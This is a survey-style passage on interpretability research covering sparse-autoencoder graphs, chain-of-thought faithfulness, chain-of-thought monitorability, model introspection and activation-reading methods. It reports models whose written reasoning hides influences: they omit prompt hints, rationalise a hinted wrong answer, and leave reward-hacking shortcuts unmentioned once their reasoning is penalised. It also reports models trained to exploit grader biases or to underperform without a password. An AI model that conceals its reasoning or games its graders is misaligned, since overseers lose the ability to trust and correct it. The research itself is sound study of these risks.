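Li's alternative, the margin graph, predicts the new score of every feature, including inactive ones, and then selects the highest-scoring features again. A feature's margin is how far its score would have to move for it to turn on or off. To compare the graphs, Li divided the size of the error in the predicted change by the size of the true change, so predicting no change would score 1. The standard graph in the invented example scores 0.95. On one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, repeating the selection reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121.

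The improvement was large only when features were likely to cross the cutoff. When Li reduced a feature's strength by 10 percent instead of ablating it, the median errors on the same pair were 0.017 and 0.010. Features turn on gradually in SAEs that use ReLU, and there the standard graph's error after an ablation was only 0.075. JumpReLU also makes features jump from zero, but Li did not test it.

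### Better predictions of features, worse predictions of the output

Li then tested whether the more accurate feature strengths also better predicted the model's output. The prompts began with phrases such as "The author near the cabinets", and Li measured how much higher Pythia-70M scored the correct verb, such as "is", than the incorrect one. For each intervention, Li wrote the predicted feature strengths back into the model, kept the SAE's old reconstruction error, and compared the result with the intervention's real effect.

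| Feature strengths written back | Average error in the change of preference |
|---|---|
| Predicted by the standard graph | 0.146 |
| Left unchanged | 0.237 |
| Exactly right | 0.269 |
| Predicted by the margin graph | 0.285 |

Even the exact strengths did worse than no change at all. The three-feature SAE shows how this can happen. Its reconstruction error before the intervention was (−0.64, 0.48). Adding that old error to each new reconstruction gives these results:

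| Feature strengths | Resulting activation | Distance from the true activation, (1, 4.2) |
|---|---|---|
| C at 3.96 (standard graph) | (1.74, 3.65) | 0.92 |
| C at 4.4 (unchanged) | (2, 4) | 1.02 |
| B at 4.2 (exactly right) | (−0.64, 4.68) | 1.71 |

The true activation changes only slightly, but replacing C with B changes the reconstruction a lot. In the real model, the reconstruction error changes at the same time and cancels the excess, but Li's test left out this change in the error. On the public TopK pairs, the features that turned on or off typically produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's own.

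The margin graph is therefore more faithful to the SAE but not to the language model. A researcher who sees B replace C might conclude that the model has switched from one concept to another, even though the model's activation has barely changed and the SAE is only representing it with a different feature. The standard graph's better result doesn't make it faithful either. It predicts the features badly, and it avoids large output errors partly because it leaves out the jumps.

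Li tested the output on only one pair of SAEs and one task, in a very small model. But the same problem appeared when Li predicted the effects of an intervention two layers later. Converting the predicted change into features at the middle layer and back gave an error of 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Passing the change through the model's own activations gave an error of 0.053. Attribution graphs built from transcoders also treat reconstruction errors as fixed, so they may lose information in the same way whenever a path runs through several features.

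## Does a model's written reasoning explain its answer?

A language model can also explain its answers in words, which doesn't require training a second network. But the explanation may describe a different method from the one the model used, just as a transcoder may match a layer's output through different steps from the layer's own. This risk depends partly on whether the model writes the explanation before or after the answer.

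### Before the answer or after it

Suppose a user asks "What is 36 + 59?", the model replies "95", and the user then asks how it got that. The explanation the model gives, called a rationale, can't have contributed to the answer, because the answer came first. Unless the model can report on its earlier internal states, it can only write something that fits "95". Rudin's objection to surrogate models, that they can agree with the original model's answer every time and still give the wrong reasons, therefore applies in full to rationales.

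A chain of thought comes before the answer. If the model first writes "36 + 60 = 96, and 96 − 1 = 95", the answer may depend on the written "96", in which case the text is part of the computation. Researchers can test this by changing the "96" and seeing whether the answer changes.

Reasoning can come before an answer without causing it, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out. The model may already have computed the answer while processing the question. A chain of thought also doesn't describe the computation inside the layers that produces each of its tokens, so even reasoning that the model relies on explains only part of how it got to the answer.

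### Two explanations that don't fit the computation

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate paths for the sum's approximate size and its last digit. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that when researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the 1.

That method correctly gives 95. But it doesn't involve estimating the sum, so if the graph is right, Haiku's description leaves out much of what the model did. This isn't very surprising, since Haiku presumably learned to describe addition from texts that people wrote, and those texts can't describe the features that a language model develops for adding numbers.

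Barez and colleagues also describe a model that seems to have worked backward from a suggested answer. Someone gave it a trigonometry problem and added "the answer is 4". The model wrote several steps that ended in 4, including a claim that a cosine was 0.8 and the observation that 4/5 is 0.8. The written steps go from the cosine to the answer, but the model apparently started with the suggested answer and wrote the cosine that would produce it. An analysis of the model's internals found that the written steps had little effect on the final answer.

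A reader with a calculator could catch the false cosine, but checking the text of Haiku's account of addition would not reveal the problem with it, because every step in it is true.

### Changing the prompt, then the reasoning

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations would mention an influence placed in the prompt. As Barez and colleagues recount, the prompts began with multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The explanations never mentioned the position of the options and instead gave reasons for whichever answer the model had chosen.

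This showed that explanations could omit an important cause. To find out whether the text had any effect on the answer, Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning instead. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences. The researchers changed them in four ways:

- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
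- They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.
- They had a language model reword the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, then let the original model continue.

In one example, the model clearly used its written reasoning. The question was what share of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30 percent own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and got 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning, the model continued to 6 percent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67 percent.

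Results varied greatly between tasks. The middle columns below show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over the points where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
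| MMLU (exam questions) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

On the algebra problems, removing the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time. On three sets of science questions, it did so less than 10 percent of the time. The improvement in accuracy from reasoning was a poor predictor of how much the model used it. On the logic questions, for example, reasoning barely improved accuracy but often changed the answer.

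Some answers in the mistake test may have changed by chance, because the model wrote the rest of the reasoning again. An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the written reasoning, may have detected the mistake, or may have reached the same answer by a different method once the mistake blocked the first.

The dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing time that a longer text allows could not explain the benefit of reasoning. Rewording made almost no difference either, which suggests that the model's choice of words did not carry hidden useful information. These results may not hold for every model, since Barez and colleagues cite later work in which meaningless filler helped on certain algorithmic tasks, particularly after special training.

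Lanham and colleagues also found that more capable models often relied less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, models relied on reasoning less as they grew larger and more as the problems got harder. So even if a model uses its chain of thought to compute an answer, its successor may write one that has little effect on the answer.

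A newer paper, *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), fits this pattern. It tested 13 models on mathematical reasoning with five kinds of inserted flaw. Arithmetic errors made small models lose 50 to 60 percent of their accuracy, but larger models lost much less. That robustness is good for users, but it makes the written reasoning less trustworthy as an explanation, unless the larger models pointed out the errors in writing before correcting them.

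### Hints that the reasoning doesn't mention

Companies train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, so their written reasoning might have disclosed more of what influenced their answers than the reasoning of 2023 models did. In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Researchers asked each model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored option A. When the model used the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

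Claude mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and R1 in 39 percent. For a group of more troubling hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, Claude's rate was 41 percent and R1's was 19 percent. The chains that omitted hints were substantially longer on average, so the models weren't leaving them out to save space.

How often a model mentions hints in its prompt depends on the model and the hint. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Chua and Evans in which R1, which was trained to reason, mentioned the hints 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training. The training seems to help, but R1 still left many influences unmentioned.

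Anthropic then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose these answers in more than 99 percent of cases, but in most test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time. One question was which of four things increases the risk of cancer: red meat, dietary fat, fish or obesity. When the hint pointed to fish, the model argued at length that fish was correct and never mentioned the hint.

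Anthropic acknowledges that these tests were contrived and that the questions were too easy to require written reasoning. A hint makes the reasoning even less necessary because it supplies the answer. The low rates are therefore good evidence that models can omit a decisive influence, but weak evidence of how often they do so when they have to work out an answer themselves.

### The case against calling it an explanation

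Barez and colleagues concluded more broadly in 2025 that nobody should treat a chain of thought as sufficient to make a model interpretable. They estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret models. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

Barez and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a transformer does many things in parallel, while a text describes one step at a time. Given 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the answer, recognize a multiplication table and calculate the result all at once. A text that describes long division covers at most one of these routes. They acknowledge that the evidence for such parallel routes comes mostly from smaller models.

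They also point to corrections that never appear in the text. In their example, a model writes that the longest side of a right triangle is 16, then uses the correct length, 13, to find the perimeter. If the other sides are 5 and 12, a reader following the written steps would get 33, while the model gets 30. The 13 must have come from somewhere other than the written calculation.

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are correct and accurately describe how the model made its decision. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, a model that makes a mistake and writes it down has given a faithful explanation, and an engineer debugging the model would want to see that mistake. But silently correcting a mistake is unfaithful under either definition.

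Chains of thought can still help people communicate with models and check the models' work, and Barez and colleagues don't recommend abandoning them. They want researchers to verify the chains, for example by removing a step or by intervening on the activations linked to it.

### Is an omission a falsehood?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied that hint tests measure whether a model discloses the hint, not whether its explanation is faithful. No short text can list everything that influenced an answer, so leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it false.

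They first reproduced the earlier results on three small models with three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking an option. At least 80 percent of the chains of thought that followed a hint did not mention it. They then replaced each of these chains with three dots. In many settings, more than 20 percent of the answers changed, and in one setting 60 percent did. So the models had often relied on reasoning that was unfaithful by the standard of the hint test.

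Next they sampled many chains for each question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90 percent. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that single chains are merely incomplete. But if each chain has a chance p of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶,

which is already 89 percent when p is 13 percent. A model that almost always leaves out the hint would therefore do well on this measure, although a user normally reads one chain. The other two hints showed little increase with more samples, which could simply mean that p was close to zero.

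The language model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was also unreliable. By the researchers' own labels, only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots test on only the chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held, but the sampling result remains doubtful.

Their best evidence comes from separating two ways that a hint can affect an answer. It can act directly, when the model reads the prompt, or indirectly, by changing the reasoning. To separate them, the researchers combined prompts and chains from different runs, using hinted chains that did not mention the hint. The probabilities here are invented:

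| Prompt | Chain of thought | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | From the run without a hint | 0.10 |
| Hint | From the run without a hint | 0.35 |
| No hint | From the run with a hint | 0.40 |

The direct effect is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, and the indirect effect is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. In the last row, the hint appears in neither the prompt nor the chain, yet the chain makes the hinted answer more likely.

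With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three small models on all three question sets. The pattern was less uniform in larger models. When the hint was in the metadata, the reasoning chains from Qwen 3 32B made the hinted answer less likely.

These results show that a chain of thought can affect the answer even if it doesn't mention the hint. But that doesn't make it a good explanation of why the model chose that answer. In the cancer example, the text may have led the model to "fish", but it doesn't show why the model argued for fish. A reader would wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without the hint.

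Unlike a good partial explanation, a chain of thought rarely states what it covers. It may be enough for checking whether an argument is valid, but not for finding out whether a professor's opinion or an applicant's race affected the result.

### When the model needs the text

Supporters of chain of thought have a stronger case when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing out its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that prompting models to reason in writing makes them more capable and puts a larger share of the relevant computation into natural language.

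The design of a transformer supports this. Information can pass through each layer only once before the model produces a token. A calculation might have 500 steps, each of which depends on the one before and takes at least one layer. A model with 96 layers can't finish that calculation in one pass, so it has to write down an intermediate result, which then goes back in at the first layer. Deleting that result should make the model fail.

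Written reasoning can be useful even when a question has no obvious steps. Dickson (2026), in *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning*, reports on a study by Google Research and the Technion in which leading models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts tested but could not recall about a third of them directly. Written reasoning helped the models recall up to 65 percent of the facts they couldn't recall directly.

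A model may need its written reasoning to reach an answer even if that reasoning doesn't explain the answer. For example, writing about a country's history might help a model recall the name of its first president without describing how the model recalled it. Even a calculation that the model needs to write out can include a number without showing why the model used it.

The hint experiments don't settle how faithful the text is on hard problems. Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often when questions were harder, which seems to count against the argument, but a harder question also gives the model more reason to take the answer from the hint instead of working it out. A better test would use problems that the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, and would change one step at a time, as Lanham and colleagues did with the television question. *Mechanistic Evidence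 for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, from February 2026, proposes a method of this kind that combines corrupted steps with measurements of the model's internal states to find the point in the chain where a step has the most influence.

### What training does to the text

If models mention more hints when they depend more on their reasoning, training on hard problems should increase the share they mention. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming, rewarding only correct results. The share of hints it mentioned at first rose by a relative 63 percent on one evaluation and 41 percent on another. It then leveled off at 28 and 20 percent of hints, despite much more training.

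Training that judges a model's written reasoning can make the model less likely to mention the shortcuts it takes. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Words related to such shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

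If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, it left about 112 unmentioned. If shortcuts then increased by 26 percent, as the signs of them did, it took 1,260 at the end and left about 459 unmentioned, roughly four times as many. The penalty changed the model's written reasoning much more than its behavior, so the reasoning became a worse explanation of its solutions.

This was a small run that did not produce a released model. But in a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the penalty is the likely cause.

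OpenAI had a similar accident with several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no clear sign that their reasoning became less informative about their behavior, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. A weaker or shorter penalty may do little damage, but OpenAI still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make written reasoning less informative. Both companies try to avoid grading it.

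Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to make written reasoning more informative. They rewarded a chain of thought for its mutual information with the output, which is how much reading the text reduces uncertainty about what the model will produce. If four answers are equally likely and reading the reasoning leaves only one, the text has supplied two bits of information. The method needs no labels for good or bad reasoning. It restored much of the lost information in models whose reasoning had become less informative, and also helped in models without that problem.

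A chain of reasoning that only said "I will answer C" would supply the same two bits of information without giving a reason. Bakker and Anwar's other results partly address this worry, because the training also made the reasoning affect the final answer more. A text that predicts the output and helps produce it is a better explanation than one that does neither, though it could still omit a hint. Zaman and Srivastava also warn against training models to mention artificial hints, because it is unclear whether the models would then mention real influences.

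### Reasoning without writing

More capable models may need to write down less of their reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base models have lower perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means that a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Companies try to lower perplexity because doing so generally makes models more capable, and this also tends to increase how much reasoning models can do without writing it down.

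Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could instead make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. Neither this ability nor the ability to solve problems without writing proves that a particular text is unfaithful, and Wang, Low and colleagues call their measures of both imperfect. But if a model can solve a problem without writing, there is less need for its text to match its computation. This agrees with a 2023 finding by Lanham and colleagues that larger models changed their answers less often after reasoning.

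In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar trend from its pre-release tests of leading models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people follow what models are doing were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

Changes to the architecture could weaken the argument that models must write down their hardest reasoning. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can complete more dependent steps without writing anything. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly has this design, according to draganover (2026) in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. OpenAI reports, in a passage quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, that Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of its misbehavior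 than those of earlier models, but this comparison can't show whether the loops are responsible.

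## Can a model report its own internal states?

If models write down less of their reasoning, people could ask them about their internal processing instead. The answer is better than a guess only if the model has some access to its own internal states. Philosophers call such access "privileged" when outsiders lack it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example. A person knows directly whether they are hungry, while others have to infer it from what that person says and does.

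The basic test is whether a model's account of itself is more accurate than the account another model gives from the same evidence. For example, a model can sometimes report the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the system picks tokens) at which it has just written a sentence. This doesn't establish self-knowledge, because a higher temperature produces odder sentences, so any reader could estimate the setting from the text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore compared models' reports on their own sentences with other models' guesses from the same prompt and sentence. The reports followed the style of the text, not the actual setting.

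### Predicting its own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behavior better than a second model trained on the same examples of that behavior. The researchers asked about a property of the answer the first model would give, such as its second character or whether it was an even number, and did not allow any written reasoning first. They fine-tuned both models on 30,000 examples of the first model's behavior and tested them on new sets of prompts.

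| Model whose answers they predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. Training GPT-4o on answers from Claude then changed its behavior. Afterward, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent, although this training included no questions about how it would behave.

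Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. When a model is asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it may first compute "Fuji" internally and then pick out the "u". Another model trying to predict that character would compute its own continuation, which could be different. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed on long answers, such as naming the main character of a story they would write. The models did not always predict themselves better than another model could. Llama predicted whether it would give in when asked "Are you sure?" with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5 percent accuracy.

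A model that predicts its own answer has not explained it, and anyone can get the answer by running the model. Later results are also divided. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to how they would behave, but that success on one task or model doesn't carry over easily to another. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed.

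### Planting a concept

Testing a report about an internal state requires knowing what the state is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by planting a known concept in the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. For a word such as "dust", he recorded the activations for "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the resulting vector v to the residual stream at one layer:

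h′ = h + αv.

Here h is the original activation and α sets the strength. In the prompt, researchers told the model that they might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one.

Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report:

- Accuracy: the report is correct.
- Grounding: the report would change if the state changed. A model that calls itself a transformer only because its training data did so fails this condition.
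- Internality: the model doesn't infer the state from its own earlier output.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state as a state before putting it into words. If a planted vector makes "love" the likeliest next word, a model that writes "I am thinking about love" may not have noticed anything.

The first two criteria together are close to what faithfulness means for such a report. The other two concern how the model arrives at the report, and Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth.

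When a concept's vector was planted at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials, before writing the word. In 100 trials with nothing planted, no released model reported a concept. The vectors also didn't make Opus answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so its reports weren't simply the result of a general tendency to agree.

With a success rate of 20 percent, a denial is very weak evidence that no unusual state is present. Positive reports look better, but 100 control trials without a false alarm are too few to show that they would be reliable in use. If the true false alarm rate were 1 percent, there would still be a 37 percent chance of seeing none in 100 trials. At that rate, if one reply in 100 involved an unusual state, 10,000 replies would yield about 20 correct reports and 99 false alarms. The details in the reports are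 even less trustworthy. Opus described one planted concept as "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that such descriptions may be made up.

Lindsey also tested the explanations that models give after answering. He put the word "bread" into Opus's reply where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the activations before that word, the model called the word intentional. So a model can use its earlier activations to explain what it wrote, although here that led it to claim a word it hadn't chosen.

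### Detecting a disturbance

Planting a concept in a model's activations makes its state unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could therefore succeed by detecting that something is odd, without detecting that its activations were altered. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept.

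Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Claude's pattern when the only options were that a thought had or hadn't been injected. But they also labeled many obsession prompts as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could reliably separate the two kinds of interference. Singh and colleagues note that a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector is too long would also detect many injections. They couldn't run the test on Lindsey's version of Claude because outsiders can't access its activations.

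Naming a planted concept is harder than noticing it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) planted 821 concepts in a Qwen and a Llama model, at many layers and strengths, and found that the models could detect a disturbance but couldn't reliably identify the concept. Claude seems better at naming concepts, since Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model named the right one. But when he planted random vectors, Opus noticed 9 out of 100, and the words it named had no discernible pattern. This suggests that it can detect a disturbance and then make up what it was.

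*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the detection of injections in open models to two groups of features. The first group, shortly after the injection, responds to disturbances in many directions and suppresses a later group that makes the model answer "no" by default. Features for famous people similarly suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features. The detection mechanism fits the idea of a general alarm, although the paper considers it more than trivial. Models could also detect injections better than they currently do. Ablating the directions associated with refusals improved detection by 53 percent, and adding a trained vector improved it by 75 percent, with few extra false positives.

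Even a model that perfectly detected disturbances imposed on its internal states might still be unable to report its ordinary computation, which is what a user is asking about when they ask whether a professor's opinion influenced an answer. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tested eight models of up to 15 billion parameters, cautions that reports of imposed disturbances are only indirect evidence about reports of undisturbed states.

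### Training a model on its own interventions

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked about ordinary computation more directly. They ran interventions on a model and trained a copy of it to predict the results. In one task, they replaced an activation with one from another prompt. In another, they removed a hint such as "Hint: A" from a multiple-choice question. The copy had to predict whether the output would change, and to what. The figures below are the share of completely correct predictions about Qwen3 8B:

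| Intervention | Trained copy of Qwen3 8B | Trained Llama 3.1 8B | Untrained Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing an activation | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen predicted that the hint mattered in only 8.6 percent of cases, although the hint changed its answer in roughly half. Training therefore corrected much of the failure to mention hints that earlier tests had found in written reasoning. But at 83.4 percent accuracy, the trained model still got about one prediction in six wrong, and the test covered only one simple kind of hint.

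The copy's advantage may come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. In a third task, models described sparse-autoencoder features of Llama 3.1 8B, and a language model graded the descriptions out of 100. The trained copy scored 76.2, and its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B rose from 63.9 to 74.1 when the researchers first trained it to translate between the two models' activations. The table compares Qwen only with a model from another family, so similarity could explain those gaps too. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes an earlier study of judgments about language in which similarity between models also explained most of the apparent advantage of self-reports.

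*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a single add-on to make models describe their own hidden behaviors, such as answering mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. It trains the add-on on many models whose hidden behaviors are known, then tests whether the add-on also works on models left out of the training.

### Putting activations into words

Other researchers train a model to read activations as it would read text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the target model and give it a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The two question marks reserve places for two activations. After the copy's second layer, software adds each activation v to the vector h already at its place, scaled to the same length:

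h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the software adds (6, 8).

The oracle is trained on about a million examples. Some are questions about instructions the target model received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and others require the oracle to guess the words just before or after the activations. After training, people can ask the oracle any question.

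Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on versions of Gemma 2 9B that another team had trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. When a Llama model was following a hidden instruction, the oracle identified the instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent.

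### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

An oracle is a second model that explains the first, so Rudin's objection to surrogates applies in a new form. Unlike a fitted formula, an oracle is a language model with knowledge beyond its inputs. It could work out what the prompt was about and answer the question from that knowledge.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) reports three controls for this on two earlier methods. The figures here are for the method that trains the reader.

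The first control removed the activations. On questions about facts such as a country's currency, a Llama model that read activations answered 64 percent correctly on average, and so did an ordinary Llama that saw only the original text. In the second control, another model reconstructed the text from the activations, and an ordinary Llama that answered from the reconstruction also averaged 64 percent. Good results on these questions therefore don't show that a method reveals anything beyond what is in the prompt.

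For the third control, they taught the target model facts about invented people. When the facts fitted stereotypes about a person's name, the reader got the country right 72 percent of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3 percent. When the countries and foods were also invented, the reader scored zero on every question. They also reversed the test by teaching the invented facts only to the reader. Its answers then matched those facts 12 to 45 percent of the time, although the target model had never learned them.

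This is strong evidence against the older methods, at least for factual questions and models of about 8 billion parameters. But part of the failure may lie in the activations, because simple classifiers trained directly on them recovered only 18 to 38 percent of the facts in one version of the test. The oracle's correct answers on the secret-word test are harder to attribute to other sources, because the word appears neither in the text nor in anything the oracle learned about that model. However, the oracle names the word only 21 percent of the time.

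Users can't easily tell which cases those are. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that an oracle's stated confidence gave no useful signal. Asking the original question twenty times and counting how often the answers agreed worked better.

The wording of the question also matters. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), an oracle read activations from a model that had already stated its recommendation. The oracle identified the recommendation in 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model was going to give, and in 11 of 16 when asked whether the model would say "walk" or "drive". Guessing between the two options would be right in about 8. A wrong or empty answer may therefore be due to how the question was worded rather than what the activations contain.

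### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in text without needing a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) train two copies of the target model together. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The trained systems explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in activations.

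The two copies could achieve this with a private code. To check, the researchers reworded the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French, and the reconstruction became only slightly worse. The descriptions could also just repeat the prompt, and they partly do. Before the main training, the researchers trained the copies on summaries of the input text, and those summaries alone explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance.

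Many specific claims in the descriptions are false. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a source the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme and claims that recurred at several tokens were more accurate. Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that on open models, unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became better at predicting behavior. Its remedy, rewarding descriptions for narrowing down the range of possible activations, limited that increase.

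Readers can check claims about the prompt in a description of a model's activations, but not claims about what the model suspects. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. A copy of the model, used to describe its activations, wrote "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". That could be the copy's own guess, since it is also a Claude model and might recognize such a scenario. To check, the researchers added vectors to the original model that were expected to strengthen or weaken the suspicion. On all six evaluations they tried, signs of suspicion in the descriptions increased or decreased to match, so the descriptions respond to the original model's activations.

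An audit of a model with a hidden motive shows how hard it is to tell whether a description comes from the model's activations or from the describing copy's own knowledge. Developers had trained the model to exploit the biases of the system that graded it, partly through documents about a fictitious Oxford study. Descriptions of its activations sometimes named the study, although the autoencoder's training data didn't contain it. But the describing copy started from the audited model's weights, so it had inherited knowledge of the study. The source of the clue may not matter to an auditor, but it matters to someone explaining a particular answer. There is some evidence that the activations contributed, because descriptions from an autoencoder trained at a later layer didn't mention the graders' biases as a general phenomenon.

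Editing a description tests more directly whether it captures something the model uses. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt the activation from both the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model. The model then rhymed with the edited plan about half the time. As with sparse autoencoders, a good reconstruction score can't show that the model uses what the description captures. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* takes its title from this distinction between reconstructing an activation and capturing what the model uses.

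## What if several explanations pass the same tests?

When researchers edited a description of Claude's planned rhyme, the model's output often changed to match, but a different description might have passed the same test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence can single out one value. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out all competing explanations.

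Lack of identifiability is different from unfaithfulness. The transcoder that skipped a step misrepresented the original network, and an intervention could prove it. When an explanation isn't identifiable, nobody has shown that any of the surviving explanations is wrong, but the evidence isn't enough to choose between them.

### Two circuits, or two readings of one

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a very small network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The output therefore always equals X.

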